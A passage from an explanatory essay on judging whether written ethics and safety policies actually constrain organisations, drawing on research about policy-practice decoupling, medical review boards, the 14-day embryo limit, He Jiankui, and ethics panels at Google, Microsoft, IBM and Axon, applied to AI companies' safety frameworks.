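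When the records are missing, investigators may have to ask the people involved what they originally intended, but even honest people can misremember. Ebersole also asked people to predict their scores on a difficult anagram task, some before attempting it and some afterwards. The predictions made afterwards were closer to the actual scores. An executive who sincerely remembers always planning to release the model at a certain level of risk may be making the same mistake.

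## Checking whether the policy is tied to anyone's duties and resources

A company can set a criterion long before its staff see any test results and still ignore it because nobody is responsible for applying it. Sociologists have studied this decoupling of policy from practice in schools, large corporations and personnel departments, though not in AI developers. They followed whole organisations over several years, which was not possible in the laboratory experiments.

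### Why organisations shield their work from their policies

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) starts from repeated findings that staff often broke their organisations' rules and left decisions unimplemented. These findings conflicted with standard theories, which held that organisations have departments, rules and plans because these coordinate work efficiently.

Meyer and Rowan argue that people in the wider society come to share ideas about what a properly run organisation has, such as a safety department or a personnel office. They call these ideas myths because people take them for granted without checking whether they work. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, which brings loans, investment and some protection from awkward questions, while one that lacks them looks negligent. For example, even an econometric analysis that nobody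 reads can make a plan more credible to investors. If the plan fails, managers can point to the analysis to show that they were prudent. A safety framework could serve an AI company in the same way.

The structures then interfere with the work, because general rules fit particular cases badly, following them costs money, and different outsiders want incompatible things. The organisation could refuse to conform, cut itself off from outsiders, admit that its policy doesn't suit the work, or promise reform. Each option has a drawback; promising reform, for instance, means admitting that the present arrangements are defective.

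Many organisations therefore keep the policy but keep it from affecting the work. Managers delegate to professionals and don't look closely at what they do. They set vague goals or count activities instead of results, as when hospitals record treatments and try to ignore cure rates. Inspections become formalities, and everyone assumes everyone else is acting in good faith. Outsiders such as accreditors and trustees often accept this because checking would be more trouble.

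Meyer and Rowan expect a wider gap between formal policy and daily work in places like schools and research units, where buyers can't easily judge the product, than in places where they can. Precautions against catastrophic misuse of AI seem similarly hard to judge, since a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the precautions worked.

A company's practice can depart from its written policy without any deceit. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where the response arose locally, without coordination across the company, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned.

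In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) distinguish two forms of decoupling. In one, practice departs from policy, as when a factory's rules require a monthly shutdown for inspection but supervisors keep the machines running. In the other, staff follow the policy, but it does little to achieve its purpose. A company might make every employee take a yearly quiz on fraudulent emails, record the scores, and never check whether fewer people fall for the emails. An AI company could likewise run every test its framework requires, even though the tests reveal little about how dangerous its models are.

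Looking for decoupling works rather like a hoop test, because it can count against the claim that a policy constrained anyone but can't prove it. A policy with no connection to the work probably didn't constrain it. Even when both gaps are closed, a policy may only describe existing habits, as parts of OpenAI's Model Spec may.

### Share buybacks that companies announced but did not carry out

Meyer and Rowan's theory does not predict very precisely which organisations will ignore their own policies. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, investigated this using stock repurchase plans, in which a company's board approves buying a stated number of the company's own shares. Investors like these plans because they return cash that executives might otherwise spend on expansion or perks. A plan typically gives a rationale but doesn't say when the company will buy, and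 executives may buy few shares or none.

The 412 large and medium-sized American companies in the study adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In an average year with a plan in effect, a company bought only about 9% of the shares the plan allowed.

Companies whose chief executives had more power over the board carried out less of their plans. The researchers judged this power by four signs:

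- how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors
- what share of the directors had joined after the chief executive
- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how much stock the directors owned

The effect was small. After the researchers controlled for company finances and other factors, an increase in power of about one standard deviation was associated with purchases 0.4 percentage points lower each year. The simple correlation was much stronger, at −0.22, so the estimate depends heavily on which other factors the model includes.

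The example of other companies mattered more. Some companies shared directors with firms that had announced share buybacks but bought nothing. These companies bought back about 2 percentage points less a year than they would have if the connected firms had completed their plans. The difference was about 3.5 points where the chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average. Executives and directors apparently learned from their contacts that a company could announce a plan without carrying it out.

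A company that leaves a buyback unfinished may have needed the cash for something else, so it has not necessarily broken a promise. Westphal and Zajac answer that surprises such as a lawsuit or a price war should not be more common under powerful chief executives. But a buyback plan is a financial policy with no moral content, and executives might feel more bound by a promise about safety.

Their earlier work suggests why companies announce policies they won't carry out. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied plans that tied executives' pay to long-term performance at more than 400 corporations over ten years. Investors reacted favourably to such plans even when companies did not carry them out, and in 54% of cases companies never granted any shares under them. Adopting a plan for show also deterred other reforms that would have reduced chief executives'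 control over their boards. This finding partly supports critics who say that AI companies' principles help to postpone legislation, although the reforms in this study were changes to corporate governance, not new laws.

### Diversity measures in 708 workplaces

If nobody's duties include carrying out a policy, assigning someone to do it ought to help. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) examined this in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, which covers 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They combined the workforce figures employers report to the federal government with a survey of when each workplace had adopted any of seven diversity measures.

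Three of the measures assign responsibility: an affirmative action plan, which sets yearly goals and normally comes with an officer to pursue them; full-time diversity staff; and a committee drawn from several departments. The remaining measures train managers, rate them on diversity, or offer employees networking and mentoring. The table shows the average percentage of managers from each group when workplaces adopted a measure, followed by the estimated percentage with the measure in place.

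| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 23.0 → 26.2 | 1.4 → 1.8 | 2.0 → 2.2 |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7 → 17.1 | 1.4 → 1.6 | 2.1 → 2.4 |
| Affirmative action plan | 13.2 → 14.2 | No clear change | 2.4 → 2.5 |
| Mentoring | No clear change | 1.7 → 2.1 | No clear change |
| Networking | 19.3 → 20.6 | No clear change | 2.0 → 1.8 |
| Rating managers on diversity | 16.0 → 16.8 | No clear change | 2.4 → 2.2 |
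| Diversity training | No clear change | 1.7 → 1.6 | No clear change |

Only committees and full-time staff were associated with gains for all three groups. After an employer set up a committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by 19%, a black woman by 27% and a black man by 12%. The absolute changes were modest because so few managers were black to begin with. Training, which 39% of the workplaces had adopted by 2002, had almost no effect on average. It looks like an example of Bromley and Powell's second form, in which staff carry out the policy without achieving its purpose.

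Training worked better where someone was responsible for the results. After managers received training, the odds for white women fell by about 9% in workplaces without federal contracts but rose by about 11% at federal contractors, which typically put a manager in charge of compliance.

The study was observational, and leaders who create a committee may already have become keener on promoting women. Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with its own past, which controls for stable differences in attitudes between employers. The results also held when they looked only at workplaces that adopted a given measure at some point, and they found little sign that change had begun two or three years before adoption. A shift in leaders' attitudes in the same year they created the committee could still explain part of the effect.

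It is also easier to hold people responsible for results that can be counted. A diversity committee can count managers every year, but an AI safety team often has no comparable measure of the danger it has prevented. Assigning responsibility might therefore help less at an AI company.

### When courts accept the policy as proof

A policy can also protect a company in court without changing what it does. American law forbids discrimination at work but gives employers little guidance on preventing it, so employers introduced grievance procedures, formal evaluations and policies against harassment. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) argue in *When organizations rule* that these structures came to symbolize compliance, first to employers and eventually to judges. In a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999, judges increasingly inferred from the presence of such structures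 alone that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the employee had little power, or when the case depended on something the judge couldn't observe, such as the employer's intent.

In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same sample to see who won. They counted a judge as deferring to a structure only if the judge relied on it without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred. The difference was especially large in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to be more favourable to employees.

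One example is *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), in which an employee said that a supervisor had harassed her. The company's complaint procedure required her to report harassment to that same supervisor and did not promise protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but found for the company, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do".

The statistics may overstate how much deference influenced verdicts. A judge who has already decided for the employer can cite the grievance procedure to make the opinion more persuasive, in which case the deference is itself a post hoc rationalisation. Readers can't easily tell from a written opinion whether deference influenced the verdict or only justified it.

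In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), another of their cases, the court properly scrutinized a company's claim that its policy against employing relatives had prevented it from promoting a woman whose husband also worked there. The court found that the company had often not applied the policy to men whose wives worked there, that nobody had mentioned the policy to her before she complained, and that promoting her would not have violated it. An investigator can make the same three checks when an AI company says that a policy required its decision.

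### How a policy adopted for show can gain force

Some policies that were at first ceremonial later govern the work, a process sociologists call recoupling. Tim Hallett described one case in *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), after observing an urban elementary school for two years. The school had professed accountability while leaving teachers largely free to run their own classrooms. When a new principal began to enforce accountability, the teachers called the result "turmoil".

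*From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) follows a government agency in a post-communist country whose officials adopted a formal budgeting system but continued to allocate money at their own discretion. To keep up appearances, they hired people trained in the new methods. These recruits believed in the methods, and as they gained numbers and influence, the agency began to use the system in earnest.

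In the school Hallett studied, recoupling required a manager with authority over daily work, and in the agency Tilcsik studied, it required committed staff who could rise to powerful positions. An AI company that hires safety researchers to run its framework may be creating similar conditions, unless the researchers leave or the company disbands their team. But each study covers one organisation where recoupling did happen, so they provide little evidence of how often it happens. It is also unclear how much the policy contributed in the school, because a principal determined to supervise teachers might have done so without it.

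Writing about corporate social responsibility more generally, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that a company can improve by announcing ideals it doesn't yet meet, because employees and outsiders can then press it to live up to them. If critics insist that companies claim only what they already do, companies may respond by saying less and aiming lower.

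A study by Jonathan Leonard, which Kalev and colleagues cite, offers some support. Among 3,091 federal contractors with affirmative action plans, employers set wildly optimistic hiring goals that virtually none of them met, yet the goals still had positive effects on hiring. However, these contractors had to evaluate their workforces every year, and federal officials could review their compliance. Christensen and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't clearly identify when an unmet aspiration becomes an excuse.

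Jon Elster's "civilising force of hypocrisy" is a narrower mechanism. He developed the idea by studying the assemblies that wrote the American constitution in 1787 and the French one from 1789. People who want something for selfish reasons usually have to argue in public that it would be good for everyone, and this restricts what they can ask for. They can't choose a principle that matches their interests too neatly, because the audience would notice the self-interest. They also have to stick to the principle when it becomes inconvenient. A landowner who opposes a neighbour's houses in the name of preserving meadows will find it awkward to build on a meadow the following year.

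This could allow a text to constrain a company even if no employee has the job of applying it, but only if an audience remembers the principle and can tell when the company has departed from it. AI companies publish their reasons but make most launch decisions in private. They also announce weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones. Elster recognised that publicity has a drawback too. The Philadelphia delegates met behind closed doors and could change their minds more easily than speakers in Paris, who had spectators to impress.

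### Who is responsible, with what means, and to whom

American rules for federal contractors provide a useful test of whether a company has given someone the means to carry out a policy. Kalev and colleagues report that the person in charge of affirmative action must have "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management" that the job requires. An investigator can apply the same test to any company document.

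The document or the company's records should identify who has to apply the policy. If a set of principles makes ethics every employee's responsibility, it may be nobody's main duty, and staff with deadlines will probably put the deadlines first. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did better by providing for a Responsible Scaling Officer. It also matters whether the person in such a post has conflicting duties, such as releasing the next model on time.

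Putting someone in charge of a policy means little unless that person has a budget and the authority to act, and ethics staff at technology companies have told interviewers that they had neither. The investigator should find out how many people and how much computing power the responsible person can use, how long before a launch they see the model, and whether they can delay it or only advise. Spending is good evidence that a policy affects daily work. OpenAI's costly new monitoring, for example, is clearly not just symbolic, whatever prompted it. The investigator should also ask whether anyone checks that the safeguards work, since a well-funded team can spend all its time on tests that reveal little.

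Finally, the investigator should find out whom the responsible person reports to. A safety officer whose pay and promotion depend on the head of product has a reason not to delay that executive's launch. Direct access to the board lets the officer go around the executive, but the buyback study is a reason to check how independent the board is. The first things to check are how many directors joined after the chief executive and whether the chief executive also chairs the board.

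## Comparing with ethics review in medicine

Medical researchers in the United States usually need permission from an institutional review board (IRB) before they enrol anyone in a study, whereas many ethics staff at technology companies can't delay a launch. IRBs therefore show what ethics review can achieve when reviewers can stop a project, and how much their written reasons contribute.

### How a review board works

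GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, traces the US system of medical ethics review to the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of African American men, some of them infected, to record how the disease progressed. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but nobody offered it to the infected men until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later, Congress required institutions seeking federal health funding for research on people to have a board review that research.

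Congress also set up a commission, whose 1979 Belmont Report named three basic principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Munn considers "beneficence" and "justice" too vague to restrict AI companies. In medicine, federal agencies turned the principles into more specific requirements, such as minimising risks and selecting subjects fairly, and gave boards the authority to apply them.

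Most of these requirements are in the Common Rule, a regulation set out in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Members can't help decide on a project in which they have a conflicting interest. The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and it generally reviews riskier studies again at least once a year. Researchers need the board's approval to change an approved study, except to remove an immediate danger.

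University officials may reject a study that the board has approved but may not approve one it has refused. This gives the board much more power than an adviser whom an executive can overrule. The board can also suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm.

Much of the rule's force comes from control over funding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), agencies may not spend federal funds on human research that fails to meet the requirements, and they can cut off a project's support. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies similar rules to trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them.

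Enforcement is patchy, however. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) has found research that went ahead without a review board's approval at several institutions, including Boston University Medical Center in 2013 and Bloomsburg University in 2020. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted about 2,300 review boards in the United States, while OHRP aimed to make only three or four routine inspections a year and the FDA averaged 133 inspections of all kinds. In an undercover test that GAO reported in 2009, one of three commercial boards approved a study of a fictitious medical device, and that board later closed.

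### What boards change

Boards seldom refuse a study outright. The National Academies' *Protecting Participants and Facilitating Social and Behavioral Sciences Research* describes a year's work at one board, which considered 168 new proposals and rejected none. It approved 28% without comment and 64% with comments, and deferred the remaining 13 proposals. Researchers resubmitted nine of those and won approval, but dropped the other four. A count of refusals would miss these four studies, which the board's objections may have ended.

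Published research doesn't fill this gap, because studies that never take place usually produce no article. For example, *The Use of Waivers of Guardian Permission in the United States*, a 2026 review of digital health studies involving children, could not establish which researchers had been refused a waiver, or why.

When boards do demand changes, they mostly want changes to the consent form, which explains a study to the people who might join it. In 2003 William Burman and colleagues examined 50 consent forms from two multi-site tuberculosis trials. A central board had already approved the forms, but local boards made a median of 46.5 further changes to each. About 85% of the changes altered the wording without affecting the meaning. The revised forms were harder to read on average, and two-thirds contained at least one error about the trial or left out something the rules required.

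Later work found a similar pattern with fewer edits. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* (2015) followed two studies through 35 boards. Fifteen boards asked for changes to the consent documents and four for changes to the research plan. About a third of the consent changes concerned readability, grammar or usage. *The stipulations of one institutional review board* (2004) found that a community hospital's board approved only 15% of 124 proposals without any demands, and that most of its demands concerned consent forms.

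A clearer consent form can matter a great deal to a patient who would otherwise misunderstand the risks. But if most edits don't change the form's meaning, they constrain how researchers write more than how they treat patients.

Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 review board meetings at ten leading academic medical centres for *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule* (2012). They checked whether members discussed the Common Rule's ethical criteria, counting a criterion only if it was relevant to the study under review and the application had not dealt with it adequately.

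| Criterion | Reviews in which it needed discussion | Reviews in which nobody mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of subjects | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Risks compared with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Minimising risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |

The boards discussed consent in 102 of 104 reviews and questioned it or asked for changes in 92. Members may have thought about the other criteria privately, so a lack of discussion doesn't prove that they neglected them. But comparing risks with benefits is a central part of the moral question, and when an application left that comparison unresolved, more than half of the boards' discussions skipped it. Consent forms may get more attention because members can suggest edits to them without knowing much about the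 treatment.

Newer research also suggests that boards handle procedure better than substance. *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards* (Hall, Feske and colleagues, 2020) looked at 140 approved studies that had gone to a full board, and found that federal guidance called for that level of review in 97.8% of them. *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* (Wilkes and colleagues, 2025) examined the written procedures of 36 boards. Nearly all mentioned basics such as study design, but many had significant gaps on study quality. *Scientific Ritual* goes further and argues that ethical discussion on boards overseeing clinical trials in Israel had shrunk to checking forms.

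Ethics review also happens outside committee meetings. The sociologist Sarah Babb served on an American board and recalls in *Regulating Human Research* (2020) that members regularly relied on the staff for guidance about the regulations. She describes a change from an amateur board to a "compliance bureaucracy". Professional staff probably make it more likely that someone applies the rules, but they may also encourage everyone to treat ethical questions as paperwork.

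None of this shows how well boards protect people. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American boards. The studies contained plenty of evidence on how boards were organised, how long they took and how much their decisions varied, but very little on whether review made research safer or more ethical. In 2023, GAO found that the responsible agencies still hadn't assessed this, partly because nobody had a validated measure. The agencies then consulted experts on possible measures, but GAO reported that they had not put any new approach into practice.

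Researchers may never propose projects they expect a board to reject, and counting edits to consent forms misses that effect. The studies are therefore better evidence about what boards do to ordinary proposals than about whether research would be worse without boards.

### Whether the reasons matter

If written principles determined the decisions, different committees should usually reach the same decision on the same proposal. *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making* (Angell, Sutton and colleagues, 2006) tested this in England, where research ethics committees do much the same job as American boards. Three committees independently reviewed the same 18 applications. For each committee, some of these looked like ordinary submissions but were duplicates of another committee's cases.

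The three committees agreed on 11 applications and disagreed on seven. One application received three different answers: one committee found it unacceptable, another asked for changes or more information, and the third considered it outside its remit. The committees asked for changes or information in 42 of their 54 decisions and approved an application as it stood in only one.

The researchers calculated a kappa of 0.286, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With so few applications, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from just below 0 to 0.73. Kappa is also hard to interpret when one answer is so common, because chance alone would produce a lot of agreement.

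*Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016) reports a larger blinded comparison in which 12 British committees reviewed a real trial involving newborn babies. Three rejected it because it would enrol babies unless their parents opted out, which most committees accepted. Britain's research ethics service has also run more than 20 exercises in which committees knowingly review the same proposal. Their decisions have become more consistent over time, but the reasons in their minutes still vary widely.

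These disagreements are good evidence that review constrains research. If one committee refuses a study that another would have allowed, the choice of committee changed what happened. But the committees followed the same national guidance, so the guidance can't explain the difference. The guidance may still have ruled out proposals that no committee would have accepted.

Precedent explains some of the variation. The historian and sociologist Laura Stark observed and recorded meetings of boards that agreed to let her. In *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), she describes how members relied on "local precedents", their own board's earlier decisions, and tended to treat a new study the same way as a similar one they had already argued about. This made each board more consistent with itself, but two boards that had started with different cases could go on disagreeing indefinitely. An AI company's reviewers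 might develop precedents too, and an investigator might be able to predict their next decision better from these than from the company's published principles.

Researchers often don't learn a board's reasons. Clapp, Gleason and Joffe (2017), in *Justification and authority in institutional review board decision letters*, analysed letters from American boards and found that they frequently demanded changes without justifying them. Some just supplied replacement wording or asked for missing information. The reasons boards did give varied a lot in clarity. The Common Rule requires a board to explain a refusal in writing and let the researcher respond, but it does not explicitly require reasons for requested changes. Since boards seldom refuse anything, they can exercise most of their power without explaining it.

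Clapp and colleagues conclude that review boards' authority rests mainly on their position as gatekeepers. Researchers comply because they can't start a study without approval, whether or not they find the board's reasoning convincing. For AI companies, this means that a review body can constrain decisions without a good written rationale.

Reasons may still affect how willingly people comply. *The Ethics Police?* (2011) notes that researchers generally accept the case for ethical oversight but often think review boards focus on unimportant details. It adds that researchers who feel unfairly treated may feel more justified in avoiding the rules. If so, explaining a demand would be most useful where reviewers can't watch everything researchers do.

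### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Embryo research is a rare case where we can observe a moral limit both before and after keeping it meant giving up research. In 1984 a British government committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks where the body will form, appears at about 15 days. Until around then an embryo can still split into twins, so the committee saw the streak as the beginning of individual development.

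The 14-day limit also had a practical reason. Embryos develop continuously, and people who disagreed about their moral status could dispute any boundary. But the committee thought the public needed a precise one, and anyone can count 14 days. Three of the committee's 16 members were not persuaded and dissented because they opposed all research on embryos.

Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. A laboratory needs a licence to keep embryos, and no licence can authorise keeping one after the primitive streak appears, which the Act treats as happening within 14 days. Breaking this rule is punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Act therefore includes the primitive streak, which was part of the committee's rationale, as well as the 14-day number. If an embryo developed unusually fast, the researcher would have to stop before day 14.

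For about 25 years, scientists gave up very little by obeying the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab, because nobody could keep one alive in a dish for much more than a week. Their compliance in those years was weak evidence that the limit constrained them. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped before reaching the limit.

The law is enough to explain why the Cambridge team stopped. The New York team, at Rockefeller University, faced no federal law setting a 14-day limit, but it stopped too and cited international guidelines. This is fairly good evidence that a text without legal force can constrain research. Other explanations are possible, since the university or a journal might have objected to a longer experiment, and nobody knows how much longer those embryos would have survived. But if either would have objected because of the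 guidelines, the text still contributed to the decision.

In 2016, the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research prohibited growing embryos past 14 days. The society removed this blanket prohibition in May 2021. It called for public discussion and said that specialised reviewers could consider longer experiments case by case where the public broadly supported them and local law allowed them.

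Defenders of the change can point out that many organs begin to form in the weeks after day 14, and that studying this period might help explain miscarriages and birth defects. These benefits were hypothetical when Warnock's committee wrote its report, because no one could do the experiments. If the limit was a compromise between scientific benefit and moral concern, it is reasonable to reconsider it when the benefit grows. Critics reply that the primitive streak appears at the same stage as it did in 1984, so if it marked a morally important boundary then, it still does. They add that a limit hardly constrains scientists if they relax it as soon as they can reach it.

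Both sides have a point, because the committee gave more than one reason for the limit. Its argument for a workable compromise supports moving the limit, but its argument about individual development does not. An investigator reading an AI company's revised policy can likewise ask which of the original reasons the new circumstances affect.

The law has proved more durable than the guideline. Britain still prohibits keeping an embryo beyond 14 days, ten years after the 2016 experiments, whereas the society dropped its ban after five. In late 2024 Britain's fertility regulator backed an extension to 28 days, but only Parliament can change the Act. The United States has no federal 14-day law, although Congress bars federal funding for research that destroys embryos. The British limit may have lasted longer partly because Parliament is slow to return to difficult subjects, but that slowness is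 useful if the aim is to stop people from dropping a rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

### He Jiankui's ethical principles

On 26 November 2018 *The CRISPR Journal* published draft ethical principles for editing the genes of human embryos. The lead author was He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen. News had broken a day earlier that he had already edited embryos and that twin girls had been born. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene whose protein HIV normally uses to enter cells.

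One of the article's five principles limited editing to serious disease, and only when a serious medical need outweighed the risks. The twins' father had HIV, but fertility clinics can prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the embryos didn't need editing to avoid getting the virus from him. Editing exposed the girls to a risk of unintended mutations in return for possible protection against an infection they could avoid in other ways.

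He Jiankui could reply that HIV is a serious disease and that lifelong resistance is worth some risk. The principle was loose enough to permit that argument, as Munn would predict when the person bound by a text also writes and interprets it. A more serious problem is that the principles appeared after the twins were born, so publishing them could not have constrained the decision to create the pregnancy. At best, they recorded views that He already held.

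The journal retracted the article in February 2019, saying that the authors had concealed their involvement in the births, an obvious conflict of interest, and that the work appeared to violate ethical norms and local regulations. Chinese guidelines from 2003 barred using gene-edited embryos to start a pregnancy. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

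The experiment also had an approval form in the name of a hospital ethics committee. The hospital denied having approved the work, and Chinese investigators concluded that He had forged the ethics documents. People don't usually forge a document unless they expect someone to ask for it, so the requirement for ethics review evidently had some force. He presumably also doubted that a genuine committee would approve the work. But nobody checked the form with the hospital in time, so a convincing form was enough to avoid a real review.

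### What carries over to AI companies

The strongest argument for reviewing a project before the work begins comes from medicine. At that stage researchers have not yet treated anyone and can change the plan relatively easily. An AI company that consults its reviewers a week before launch has already paid for training and promised the product to customers.

Early review is harder for AI, though. Researchers planning a drug trial set out what they will do to each patient, whereas a developer may not know what a model can do until after training and testing. A company would therefore need something more like the boards' continuing review, with approval before a large training run, another decision before release, and authority to suspend the model if it later proves more dangerous than expected.

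The need for independent reviewers also applies to AI, but an outside reviewer isn't necessarily independent. In 1969 the government convened a panel of experts to consider whether to end the Tuskegee study, and the panel recommended continuing it. Commercial boards have no tie to the institutions whose research they review, but they earn money by reviewing studies. GAO found that their share of research on certain experimental drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, and that some policymakers worried about the profit motive. According to GAO, the FDA later found that these boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards selected for inspection. If an AI company can choose its own reviewer, disagreement like that among Angell's committees becomes a serious problem, because the company can look for a lenient reviewer.

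A company can copy the written powers of a medical ethics board more easily than the law that backs them. *The Ethics of Innovation* (2021) describes a voluntary ethics board set up by a charity that works on contraception for cats and dogs. The charity did not decide beforehand whether the board's judgments were binding. Staff respected the board and the two sides resolved their few disagreements by talking, so nobody tested its authority. The article still recommends deciding this in advance, and generally giving such a board the power to reject a study. That advice matters more for an AI company, where a refusal could cost a great deal of money. Executives who give reviewers a veto can usually withdraw it unless someone outside the company can object.

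Medical rules don't cover most of what technology companies do. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this affected the emotions they expressed. Researchers at Cornell University worked on the study, but Cornell decided that its ethics board did not need to review it, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule.

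Boards' experience with consent is also of limited help. Patients in a trial can usually read about the risks and decline to take part, and boards spend much of their effort making sure that choice is informed. If someone uses a released model to attack a hospital's computers, nobody will have asked the patients there whether they accept that risk.

Under the Common Rule, institutional review boards (IRBs) should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the research risks they consider. Many AI principles and safety frameworks are about those wider effects, and a few universities have begun to review such effects separately before funding computer science projects. Decades of research on IRBs therefore provide a lot of evidence about the power to withhold approval, but hardly any about how well a committee can judge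 a technology's effects on society. The 14-day limit on embryo research is a closer comparison in that respect, since it addressed a concern shared well beyond the laboratory. But that limit is counted in days, and developers have no equally simple way to measure how dangerous a model is.

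## Checking whether company reviewers can stop or change a product

Reviewers inside technology companies lack the legal backing that medical review boards have. The best way to judge their power is to look at what happened when they objected to something the company wanted to sell.

### Refusals at Google, Microsoft and IBM

In September 2021 Reuters described several such cases after interviewing the people in charge of AI ethics at three companies. The table summarises the version that Claims Journal published.

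| Proposal | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud: AI to help a financial firm choose borrowers | "Lemonaid", a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers | Unanimous refusal in October 2020 |
| Google: new services that read emotions | Advanced Technology Review Council, more than a dozen top executives and engineers | Held back |
| Microsoft: software that copies a voice from a short sample | Sensitive Uses panel, which consulted the company's president | Release with restrictions, after more than two years of debate |
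| IBM: face recognition adapted to spot fevers and face coverings | AI Ethics Board, about 20 department leaders | Refusal |

The lending case is the best evidence of constraint, because refusing meant giving up a chance at a foothold in a market that Google Cloud expected to be worth billions of dollars a year. The committee objected that a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. But American law already forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so a company without an ethics committee might have hesitated too.

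IBM probably gave up less. Six months after refusing the request, it announced that it was leaving the face-recognition business, and it may already have been losing interest. But its board did consider other ways to meet the client's need, and concluded that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy because nobody would keep the photos. Unlike the Justice Department in the census case, IBM's board was willing to discuss alternatives, which suggests that its concern about privacy was real.

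Microsoft's panel changed a product without stopping it. Customers could use the voice software only if Microsoft verified the consent of the person whose voice they copied, and a team trained in company policy had to approve each purchase.

All three companies had published AI principles by then, but Reuters did not name any written principle that the panels had applied. Google Cloud's most specific written policy grew out of its earlier refusals. Its review committee, Lemonaid, had rejected three similar lending proposals over the previous year, and Tracy Pizzo Frey, a committee member, and a counterpart in sales wanted a broader ruling. The committee therefore adopted a policy of declining all deals related to creditworthiness until research on unfair bias had caught up.

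That policy can't explain the earlier refusals, but it could constrain later decisions by discouraging salespeople from pursuing lending deals. Google's decision on emotions also affected a product outside the original proposals. After the council held back new services, another Cloud committee blocked a plan to add 13 emotions to a photo-labelling tool and began reviewing the four expressions the tool had recognised since 2015.

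These accounts came from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had an interest in showing that their panels mattered. Reuters also didn't report how many projects the panels had approved, so readers can't tell from the story how strict the panels were.

For Microsoft, we now know how many cases reviewers see. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,900 submissions to its Sensitive Uses team since 2019, including more than 450 from July 2025 to June 2026. Staff must submit a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

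- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or opportunities in life
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict people's human rights

These criteria determine which projects get a review, but not what the reviewers should decide. But Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* also describes a separate category of "restricted uses", which are subject to specific limits, typically on development or deployment. The company has also said it declined to build and deploy some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

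The number of reviews doesn't show how often reviewers refused a project or made a team change it. More than 450 a year is almost nine a week, so few projects can get close to the scrutiny the voice software received. An investigator would also want the outcomes, especially for the nearly 30% of cases that involved custom work for a particular customer, where a refusal could cost Microsoft that sale.

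### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police. Its case is unusually well documented because its reviewers were outsiders who could speak publicly. In April 2018 the company set up an ethics board that could only give advice. Its members came to include academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials.

The Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) set out a four-step process for evaluating products, with guidance on assessing their benefits and costs. It also gave early advice on face recognition, which the board thought too unreliable for body cameras. The board was particularly concerned that the technology worked less well for some races and genders. It asked Axon to commit not to develop face-matching products, and Axon agreed. But in a statement quoted by Complex, chief executive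 Rick Smith promised only that Axon would not sell such products for its body cameras "at this time".

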